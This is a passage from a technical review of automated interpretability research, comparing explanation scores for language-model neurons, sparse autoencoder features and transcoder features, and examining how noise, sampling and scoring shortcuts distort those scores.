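The formula also shows roughly how much mixing it would take to produce the low scores. With three triggers the ceiling is still 0.58. A neuron would need about 44 equally strong triggers to bring it down to 0.15, the average score in 2023, and more if the explainer may list several of them. Either a typical neuron helps to store dozens of concepts, or the explainer and the scorer also lowered the scores considerably.

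Some neurons mix more than two or three things. One neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The model's single MLP layer has 512 neurons. A sparse autoencoder with eight features per neuron recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 256 per neuron recovered 94.5 percent. These figures are consistent with the layer representing far more concepts than it has neurons, though Cammarata now disputes that most neurons mix concepts.

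### Neurons and dictionary features under one explainer

If mixing concepts limits how well neurons can be explained, the same explainer should do better on units that separate the concepts. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tested this with a person as the explainer. One author judged neurons and dictionary features from the one-layer model without knowing which were which. For each unit, the judge formed a hypothesis about its meaning, then graded how well it held in different intervals of activation strength. The judge graded 412 intervals across 162 units.

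The rubric awarded up to 14 points, based on the judge's confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it matched both the text that activates the unit and the tokens that the unit makes more likely. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the judge could not form a hypothesis. The median feature interval got 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The neurons' low scores are hard to blame on a weak language model, since a person did the explaining. However, the scores reflect one person's judgement of a very small model, and people can also miss patterns.

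The judge looked at weak activations as well as strong ones because many neurons that seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples show other meanings in weaker ones. The top-and-random scores of 2023 may therefore have made neurons look easier to describe than they are.

Anthropic's language model Claude then described both kinds of unit and predicted their activations on 540 tokens per unit. Its predictions were significantly better for features. Using only the descriptions, it also had to identify the tokens that a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent. The sparse autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, not from their effect on the output, so its training could not have fitted the features to this test. Selection gave the features a small advantage, because Bricken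 and colleagues excluded the 460 features, out of 4,096, that never fired or fired extremely rarely.

One of the features responds to Hebrew script. Its correlation with the most similar neuron is only 0.1, and Bricken and colleagues found no neuron with Hebrew among the examples that activate it most strongly. An explainer that describes the layer one neuron at a time would be unlikely to discover that the layer tracks Hebrew, however capable it was.

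*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

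The features were not just copies of the more readable neurons. For 82 percent of them, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature. But Templeton and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The neurons came from the MLP layers, so the two sets of units differed in location as well as in kind.

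Paulo and colleagues included features from both locations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored all the descriptions. To make the neurons as selective as features, the researchers counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active. The table gives median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
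| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In Llama, features from the MLP scored almost as high as features from the residual stream, so location explains little of the gap between features and neurons. Changing the unit made a much larger difference here than changing the explainer. Replacing Llama's neurons with MLP features added 0.24 to the median fuzzing score, while moving from an 8B to a 70B explainer had added only 0.06.

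Paulo and colleagues' neuron scores for Llama are barely above those of random descriptions, but part of that result must come from how they chose the excerpts, wrote the descriptions and scored them. Transluce's descriptions of neurons in the chat version of the same model averaged 0.38 on simulation, even with a prompted simulator. Transluce's set-up was more favourable, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, but its descriptions could not have averaged 0.38 if the neurons had nothing to describe.

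Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features and neurons involved in recalling facts, such as where a person worked. They chose features and neurons that were strongly active on a set of factual prompts in two Gemma 2 models, and GPT-4o-mini predicted their activity. Features taken after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons. That puts the neurons at around 0.15, close to the score of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

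Chen and colleagues recognised that averaging over selected units somewhat biases the comparison against neurons, because one fact can activate 20 or more neurons but fewer features. They therefore also ranked the units by activation and compared them one at a time. The most active features scored about 0.7 and the most active neurons below 0.4. This gap was less than fourfold, but still larger than any gain from a better explainer in the simulation results of Transluce, EleutherAI and others.

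Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing up the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.64, twice the score of the next best method, independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activity is statistically independent. Principal components and random directions did no better than independent component analysis. Replacing neurons with another set of directions is therefore not enough to get high scores.

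Later controls have reduced the lead of sparse autoencoder features in some comparisons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these features.

### Transcoders

The choice of unit also matters among dictionary features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input, also using a few active features. Its features therefore have to describe what the MLP does with its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only has to compress the output.

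Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two, along with a version they call a skip transcoder:

y = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The term W_skip · x handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is linear in the input, so the features don't have to. Llama 3.1 70B again wrote and scored the descriptions. The table gives average simulation scores for 50 features of each kind, with 32 features active per token.

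| Subject model | Sparse autoencoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The gains range from 0.09 to 0.19 with the same explainer and scorer. By comparison, GPT-5 gained 0.07 on a simulation test when it could run experiments. Plain transcoders, which lack the linear skip connection, scored 0.46 on Pythia 160M, so almost all of the gain there comes from modelling the MLP's function.

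A method could get higher scores by learning simpler features that leave out much of what the subject model does. To check this, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose replaced the real MLP output with the reconstructed one and measured how much worse the subject model predicted text. On Gemma 2 2B, loss rose by 1.6 percent with the sparse autoencoder and by 0.53 percent with the skip transcoder. The skip transcoder's features, which were easier to describe, therefore also preserved more of the model's behaviour. Their descriptions also remained more accurate on weak activations, as expected if the features mix fewer concepts.

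These results are evidence that the explainer is not the only reason dictionary features score low. If a sparse autoencoder's features score 0.35 and a transcoder's features score 0.44 for the same model, some of the shortfall from a perfect score is due to the sparse autoencoder. But even the best transcoder features averaged only about 0.5, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to the features and how much to Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer.

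### Searching for directions that are easy to explain

Bills and colleagues also changed the units in their 2023 study. They searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, starting from random ones. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, each round of the search had two steps. GPT-4 described the current direction and simulated its activity from the description. Then the procedure adjusted the direction itself to bring its real activity closer to the simulation. If xᵢ is the layer's activation vector on token i and sᵢ is the simulated activation, the adjustment changes the direction v to increase

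r(v) = correlation between v · xᵢ and sᵢ

The simulated activations stay fixed during this step, so r is a smooth function of v and the procedure can increase r by gradient ascent. The directions it found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

This is a far larger gain than any change of explainer has produced. It rules out one extreme version of the other views, because it shows that GPT-4 and the scoring method could produce high scores in layer 10, given suitable units. However, the search maximised the same score used to measure the improvement. Automated interpretability normally looks for a description that fits a given unit, while this search also looks for a unit that fits a given description. For fixed simulated activations, the best direction is the one ordinary linear regression would find. A direction that tracks "words about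 cooking" may exist in a layer just because the layer contains information about cooking, even if the rest of the model never uses that direction.

### Training models to have readable neurons

A researcher can also change the neurons by training the subject model differently. Bills and colleagues trained models with different activation functions (the nonlinear step in the MLP), including a sparse one, and explanation scores rose. The explainer had not changed, so the gain must have come from the neurons.

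Anthropic had tried the same approach a year earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they call SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax converts numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share makes the neurons compete. The activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that relies on one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps almost all of its strength, but one spread evenly over four, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter. This favors giving each concept its own neuron.

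The evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, read text that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether a clear hypothesis came to mind quickly. They judged 60 neurons from SoLU models and 60 from ordinary models at each of five model sizes, without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. The share of readable neurons was 35 percent in ordinary models and 60 percent in SoLU models, with a smaller gain in the largest models. No language model judged the neurons, so weak explainers can't account for the difference. But the evaluators saw only strong activations, where neurons that respond to several things often seem to respond to just one.

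SoLU alone also made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, a loss that fits the superposition hypothesis. Adding layer normalisation afterwards, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size, restored the performance. Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in. SoLU shrinks the activations of a concept that is spread over many neurons, but the rescaling can enlarge them again. Some concepts would then be easier to read than before, while others would be hidden in small activations that nobody looks at. The rise to 60 percent may therefore overstate how much more of the layer's content became readable.

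Anthropic later pushed the idea to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but Bricken and colleagues found that the neurons still weren't clean. They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average losses are

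one feature: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

two features: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training favours the mixed neuron because it gives a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't fully rid language models of mixed neurons. They instead turned to sparse autoencoders, whose training objective doesn't reward mixing in this way. On this account, the highest explanation score a neuron can reach can be low even without superposition.

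In a more recent test, *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) added gates that let only the most relevant neurons and attention units stay active during training. The training objective rewarded good predictions both with and without the gates, and the finished model runs without them. GPT-4o mini then described and scored every neuron in one such model and in an ordinary one. The average explanation score was 0.46 for the model trained with gates and 0.41 for the ordinary one.

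That gain is small, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts new text, rose from 5.73 to 6.66. Both models also had only about 3 million parameters and learned only from simple children's stories. Still, the ordinary model's average of 0.41 is well above GPT-2 XL's 0.15. The scoring set-ups differ, but the contrast fits a pattern that Bills and colleagues had already found.

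### Larger subject models

When Bills and colleagues applied their method to subject models of different sizes, explanation scores fell steeply as the subject models grew, and rose only slowly as the explainer models grew. If both trends continued, better explainers would not make up for the drop in scores on larger subject models.

Superposition could explain the fall in scores, but the hypothesis doesn't clearly predict it. A larger model has more neurons, so it could give more concepts a neuron of their own, though it may also have learned more concepts. Neurons become more mixed only if the number of concepts grows faster than the number of neurons. The fall in scores is consistent with this, but it doesn't independently measure the number of concepts.

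Scores could also fall because a larger model may have neurons with a single but subtler role, which depends on long passages or on ideas that are hard to put into a short phrase. GPT-4 would explain such neurons less well because it read only a few short excerpts. The simulator may also apply a correct description of a subtle pattern less accurately than a description such as "the word 'stop'". In that case, scores would fall even if each neuron had a single role and the explainer had described it correctly.

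Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, studied how size affects interpretability, without using written descriptions. They had expected that scale might help, partly because larger models have less need for superposition. They compared nine image-recognition networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and recruited more than 1,900 people online.

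Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Around 30 people judged each unit, for a total of over 130,000 responses. When the examples were natural photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy was no higher for larger networks or for networks trained on more data. It was slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

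In the study, better vision models did not have more readable units. People judged the readability, so a weak language model can't explain why the units were hard to read. The result also contradicts the hope that scale would solve the problem by giving each concept its own unit.

Those who blame the explainers can point out that readability stayed nearly level in the vision study, while scores in the language study fell steeply. The vision study's participants didn't have to put anything into words, so the steep fall may come from requiring an explainer to turn examples into a sentence. The comparison is loose, though, because the networks differ in kind as well as size. The largest vision model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and the vision models' range of sizes may have been too narrow to reveal a decline.

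Mixed units can also score well on the vision test. If a unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, the nine example images will probably include both. A participant can then choose the right new image by matching it to either kind, without noticing that the unit is mixed. When Zimmermann and colleagues used new images with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply, although the units were the same. This is the study's strongest evidence for blaming the scoring, because making the test harder changed the scores far more than changing the network did.

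## The case that the scores mislead

An explanation score, like accuracy in the vision study, can change when only the test changes. According to the third view of the low scores, the scoring is so flawed that no one can tell from a score whether the explainer was weak or the unit was uninterpretable.

Faults in scoring can introduce noise or bias. Noise comes from chance, such as which excerpts are in a unit's test. It raises some scores and lowers others, so it largely cancels out in an average over thousands of units. Bias moves scores in one direction and remains in the average. Noise can therefore explain a particular neuron's low score in 2023, but of the two, only a downward bias could explain the average of 0.15.

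### How well scores repeat

To measure how well scores repeat, van der Ben and colleagues scored dictionary features again and again, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The features came from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 150 to 270 features per experiment. Gemini Flash, a Google model, did all the scoring. The experiments varied

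- the corpus: the Pile (a mixed text collection), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random selections of ten excerpts from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

The four measures were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. To measure purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. Purity is high if the passages that express the concept are also the ones that activate the feature most.

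Their measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Between-feature variance comes from stable differences among features, and within-feature variance comes from changes in a feature's score between runs. At an ICC of 1, each feature gets the same score in every run. Near 0, a feature's score in one run gives almost no information about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

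| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A feature's score was very inconsistent across different sets of excerpts, while detection scores were fairly stable across explainers. In all five draws of excerpts, Gemini Flash described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations and mathematical expressions, yet the feature's simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A single low score is therefore poor evidence against either the explainer or the unit.

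The stability across explainers is less informative than it looks. Both explainers are small models of similar ability, so the experiment doesn't show how well a much better one would do. Van der Ben and colleagues also kept the excerpts fixed when they swapped explainers, so a feature that happened to get easy excerpts would have scored well with both. The stable 75 to 85 percent of the variance in detection scores therefore includes chance differences in how easy the excerpts were, as well as real differences between features.

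The draws also moved the averages, which noise alone should not do. The table gives the average simulation score in each draw:

| Subject model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If chance had affected each feature independently, averages over 150 or more features would hardly have changed between draws. They changed by about 0.6, in almost the same pattern for two unrelated models, so something must have affected all the features in a draw together. The software may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked excerpts of the same ranks in the same order. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing this shared shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on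 Apertus, so the scores of single features would still be barely consistent from one draw to the next.

Van der Ben and colleagues' simulation scores may be noisier than OpenAI's. They describe simulation as a token-by-token measure, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per text. A correlation computed from a handful of texts varies more than one computed from the 640 tokens in OpenAI's ten excerpts.

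Rankings were just as unstable. For each pair of draws, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest scores. On simulation, the two lists overlapped no more than random lists would. Even on detection, the two explainers' lists overlapped only 2.6 times as much as chance on Pythia (one shared feature out of ten) and 6.1 times on Apertus (three out of ten). This is partly because detection used yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten silent passages, so scores could only move in steps of 0.05 and many features tied.

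### Pipeline choices and architectures

Researchers often use explanation scores to decide which kind of sparse autoencoder has more interpretable features, so Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. On Pythia's simulation scores, they attributed 50 percent of the variance to the draw, 38 percent to the corpus, 5 percent to the explainer, 4 percent to the wording and 2 percent to the architecture. The percentages differ somewhat between the main text and the appendix, but in both, the pipeline choices together account for more of the variance than architecture does, on every measure and in both models.

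This result is limited because it compares the combined effect of four pipeline choices with the effect of one architectural choice. Architecture alone accounted for 15 percent of the variance in Apertus's detection scores, more than either the explainer or the wording. The five percentages also add up to about 100, so they leave out stable differences between features, and the shared shift between draws inflates the percentage attributed to the draw.

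Most importantly, van der Ben and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with one another, not with neurons. The architectures differed little to begin with. The largest gap on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, and the same two architectures scored almost identically on fuzzing. Pipeline choices can outweigh a gap that small, but they may not outweigh the much larger gap between neurons and dictionary features.

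### Descriptions that depend on the corpus

Changing the corpus can change a feature's description as well as its score. One Apertus feature appeared to respond to headings and titles in excerpts from the Pile, to passive constructions in excerpts from Wikipedia, and to assembly language in excerpts from GitHub. A Pythia feature was described as responding to bacteria and infections on the Pile, but to computer viruses on code. Both descriptions had high simulation scores, 0.87 on the Pile and 0.79 on code, because each was tested on text from the same corpus used to generate it.

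According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that explanations depend on the data researchers search for top activations. A description can therefore score high on one corpus while covering only part of what the unit does.

Some of this variation comes from the units themselves. A feature for infections may respond to both kinds of virus, and a feature that only fires on code should score differently on Wikipedia. This can't explain why scores also differed between the Pile and C4. Both consist largely of general web text, yet the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than expected by chance.

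### Passing the test without a description

A scorer can also be right for reasons unrelated to the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen first looked for such shortcuts in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random dictionary features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't, with some tokens marked in each. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, because the software cut the passages around it. The ninth token is therefore almost always marked in the activating passages and almost never in the others.

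A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring were given the description and reached 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Xupeng Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code. If the marks in silent passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which counts marks regardless of their positions, scored 0.969 because silent passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating passages had 1.9.

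EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. It always marks the same position in passages where the feature is inactive, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The software also gave the explainer ten of the 50 passages it later used to test each feature, which could inflate scores too.

OpenAI's simulation tests from 2023 contain a different shortcut. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts full activity for every token in those five excerpts, and none elsewhere, scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulated activations. Xupeng Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because its input didn't include the excerpts' order. Still, the rule shows how much of a simulation score depends on separating active excerpts from quiet ones.

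The correlation splits exactly into a part within excerpts and a part between them:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and simulated activations after subtracting each excerpt's average from both, so it measures whether the simulator picks the right tokens within an excerpt. r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and simulated averages, so it measures whether the simulator picks the right excerpts. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for simulated activations.

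For example, suppose that a unit has activations of 0, 6 and 0 in one three-token excerpt and of 0, 0 and 0 in another. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second doesn't identify which token activates the unit. Its r_w term is zero, but r_b and η̂ are both 1, so its score equals η. The excerpts' averages are 2 and 0, so the squared deviation between excerpts is 6, out of a total of 30. The score is √(6/30), or about 0.45.

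In OpenAI's tests, η averaged 0.288, so a simulator given only the true average activation of each excerpt would have beaten GPT-4 by a wide margin. GPT-4 had some skill with tokens, since its r_w averaged 0.143, but the pooled score doesn't separate that skill from the ability to recognise active excerpts.

### Did the simulator cause the low scores?

Xupeng Chen also had other models simulate the same 400 neurons from GPT-4's original descriptions. The neurons, descriptions and excerpts stayed the same, so this comes close to a direct test of whether GPT-4's simulations caused the low scores. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that gain came from differences between excerpts, so Jev was only slightly better at picking out tokens within them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.125.

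On this evidence, the choice of simulator had little effect on the low average score in 2023. But the test included no current frontier model, and Transluce's fine-tuned simulator raised scores by 0.23 on a different set of neurons. A specialised simulator might therefore also raise the 2023 scores.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning a simulator could come from patterns in the test passages. Xupeng Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's passages and descriptions. A copy trained without the descriptions scored 83 percent as high on new features. On passages where a token's position was not a shortcut, the model trained with descriptions scored 63 percent lower.

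One way to check whether a scorer relies on the description is to give it another unit's description and see whether the score falls. With shuffled descriptions, Jev's score on the OpenAI neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Xupeng Chen then built cleaner tests for 49 GPT-2 small features by cutting 64-token passages from web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore carried information about the units, and these scorers used it.

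It is less clear whether the position shortcut changes which features look most interpretable. Jev's scores were lower on the clean passages for 44 of the 49 features, but the features ranked similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. Xupeng Chen's preregistered test did not show that the shortcut had changed the ranking. The stored scorers also did not seem to follow the shortcut. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule was wrong, they accepted 28 of 33 activating passages and rejected all 15 silent ones.

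This is weak evidence that the rankings are sound, since it covers only one simulator and one sparse autoencoder. Also, in trials with artificial scores, the test detected reordering every time only when the shortcut accounted for at least 70 percent of the score.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Some scoring errors predictably make scores too high. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI's 2023 method gave a high score to a description that covers every use of "stop", although the unit doesn't fire on most of those uses.

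A description's recall is the share of the unit's activity that it covers, and its precision is the share of matching cases in which the unit is active. The description "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision. Gao and colleagues argue that the 2023 score depends too much on recall, and that this matters more in larger sparse autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so they used much simpler explanations made of short token patterns.

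Huang and colleagues worked out why a top-and-random test seldom catches such errors. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and that its description is "2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the mistake, and the test has just five random excerpts. If a share n of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the random half of the test will miss the error 99.5 percent of the time. The description can then get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

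To test precision directly, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected text on which each neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", fired on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not on one containing "Thursday", and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia.

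The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so weak, unsystematic activity could lower recall even when the description fitted the neuron's strong activity well. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the original scores and F1, which combines precision and recall. But all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is a poor guide to how the two measures compare across all neurons.

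Vague wording can also lower scores. More than 30 percent of the 2023 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a description mentions pizza and related foods, it is unclear whether pasta counts. If the scorer predicts wrongly, the score drops, even if the explainer correctly identified what activates the neuron.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with a given description help the model use the concept described. They replaced the neurons' activations on one prompt with their activations on another. For instance, if neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", inserting their activations from the same prompt with 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by the scores of their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, while neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had a much larger effect.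 The layers therefore contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions and scores failed to identify them. This is evidence against blaming low scores on the units alone, although changing the model's answers took hundreds of neurons together.

### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which measures can detect a bad description. They used vision and language models with labels recording where each concept was present, so errors by a scorer could not affect the results. One test deleted half of the correct labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which each measure's score fell.

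| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |

Correlation is a good measure on a random sample, but not on one that mixes top-activating and random excerpts, so the problem with the 2023 score is how excerpts were chosen, not the formula. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found poor F1 among high-scoring descriptions.

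Balanced accuracy, the usual summary for detection and fuzzing, fails because most units are rarely active. Suppose that a unit is active on a share p of passages and that its description covers all of these plus an equal number of others. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

1 − p / (2(1 − p))

For a unit active on one passage in a thousand, the fall is only 0.0005. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the unit is, because half of the description's positive predictions are wrong. Detection tests contain a higher share of activating passages than ordinary text does, but their non-activating passages are usually random. Few of these contain the word "stop", so the test seldom penalises an overly broad description.

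Generative accuracy has the opposite fault. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, tests of this kind favour descriptions that are too narrow. Trained explainers and GPT-5 used as an agent made their largest gains on this measure.

The bias towards broad descriptions makes scores too high, so it can't explain the low average score from 2023. Instead, it casts doubt on the high scores, including those of the thousand or more neurons that reached 0.8.

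### Which comparisons survive

Large differences between averages are the most reliable, provided that both groups went through the same procedure. For example, the median detection score differed by 0.26 between Llama's MLP features and its top 32 neurons. The average detection score on Pythia varied only from 0.66 to 0.69 across the four corpora and from 0.61 to 0.63 across the five draws. Detection examples contain no marked tokens, so the shortcuts in fuzzing can't have produced the gap. The gap's exact size is less certain. If tests overrate broad descriptions most when the units are rare and specific, they may inflate the scores of dictionary features more than those of neurons. Features from networks with random weights can also score well.

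In four comparisons, transcoder features scored 0.09 to 0.19 higher on simulation than sparse autoencoder features, with 50 features of each kind per model. In the Pythia experiments, single features' simulation scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.06 between two averages of 50 features. Chance could explain the smallest gap, but it is unlikely to explain why all four favour transcoders.

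Differences between explainers are mostly smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.01 over Llama 3.1 70B on simulation is too small to interpret. Li and colleagues' trained explainer beat Neuronpedia's labels by 0.02 on 1,550 features. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small enough that another corpus or scorer might reverse it. Transluce's automated descriptions outscored those of its human expert under two different simulators, so that lead has better support.

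Scores for single units are the least reliable. One low score isn't enough to call a neuron uninterpretable, and a list of the ten most interpretable features may change considerably with a new draw of excerpts. Averaging scores over several draws would reduce this noise.

Pass rates such as the 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL neurons above roughly 0.7 have a related problem, because they compare a single score for each neuron with a threshold. Far more neurons lie just below the threshold than above it, so noise moves more neurons above it than below it. Lee and colleagues retested high-scoring neurons and found that their scores dropped, which is consistent with this. If OpenAI had averaged each neuron's score over several sets of excerpts, the share above 0.7 would probably have been even lower.

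## Do neurons once judged unreadable become readable with better tools?

GPT-2 XL's neurons have not changed since 2023, so describing them again with better tools is the most direct test of whether weak explainers caused the low scores. According to the Hindustan Times, Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, used current AI tools to study 500 randomly chosen neurons and found one main meaning in about 70 percent of them. In 2023, only 1.7 percent of all 307,200 neurons counted as interpretable, roughly the share whose descriptions scored above 0.7.

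Sampling error can't explain the difference. With 500 neurons, the 70 percent figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and at the 2023 rate only eight or nine neurons in the sample would have been readable. But Cammarata changed the standard as well as the tools, from a score above 0.7 on a prediction test to a judgement that the neuron has "one main meaning".

### Neurons with one main job

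In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can read most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

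Cammarata counts poles because neurons in models such as Qwen3-32B can be strongly active in both directions. Each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

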